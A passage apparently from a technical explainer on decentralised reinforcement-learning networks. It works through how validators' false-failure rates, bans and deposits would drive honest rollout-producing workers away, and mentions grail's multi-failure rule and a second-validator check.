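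If validators banned workers after a single failure, even a small error rate would add up over a long run, and the most productive honest workers would be the most likely to be banned. For example, validators might inspect 5% of rollouts and wrongly fail one honest rollout in 10,000. An honest worker that submitted 128 rollouts in each of 100 windows would send 12,800, of which validators would inspect 640, giving it a 6% chance of a wrongful ban. If it submitted 7,000 rollouts per window, they would inspect 35,000, and the expected number of false failures would be 3.5.

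An honest worker will also leave if its expected losses exceed its profit. For a worker that makes a profit of 0.1 cents per rollout, a $50 deposit with the same inspection and error rates gives an expected loss of 0.025 cents per rollout, a quarter of its profit. With an error rate of 1%, the expected loss would be 2.5 cents per rollout, and no honest worker would take part for the money.

grail's practice of requiring several failures before acting on its less reliable test makes such losses rarer. An organiser could also withhold payment for a doubtful batch while a second validator repeats the check, and confiscate the deposit only if both agree. This would help against random errors, but if an unusual graphics card caused the failure, both validators might well make the same mistake.
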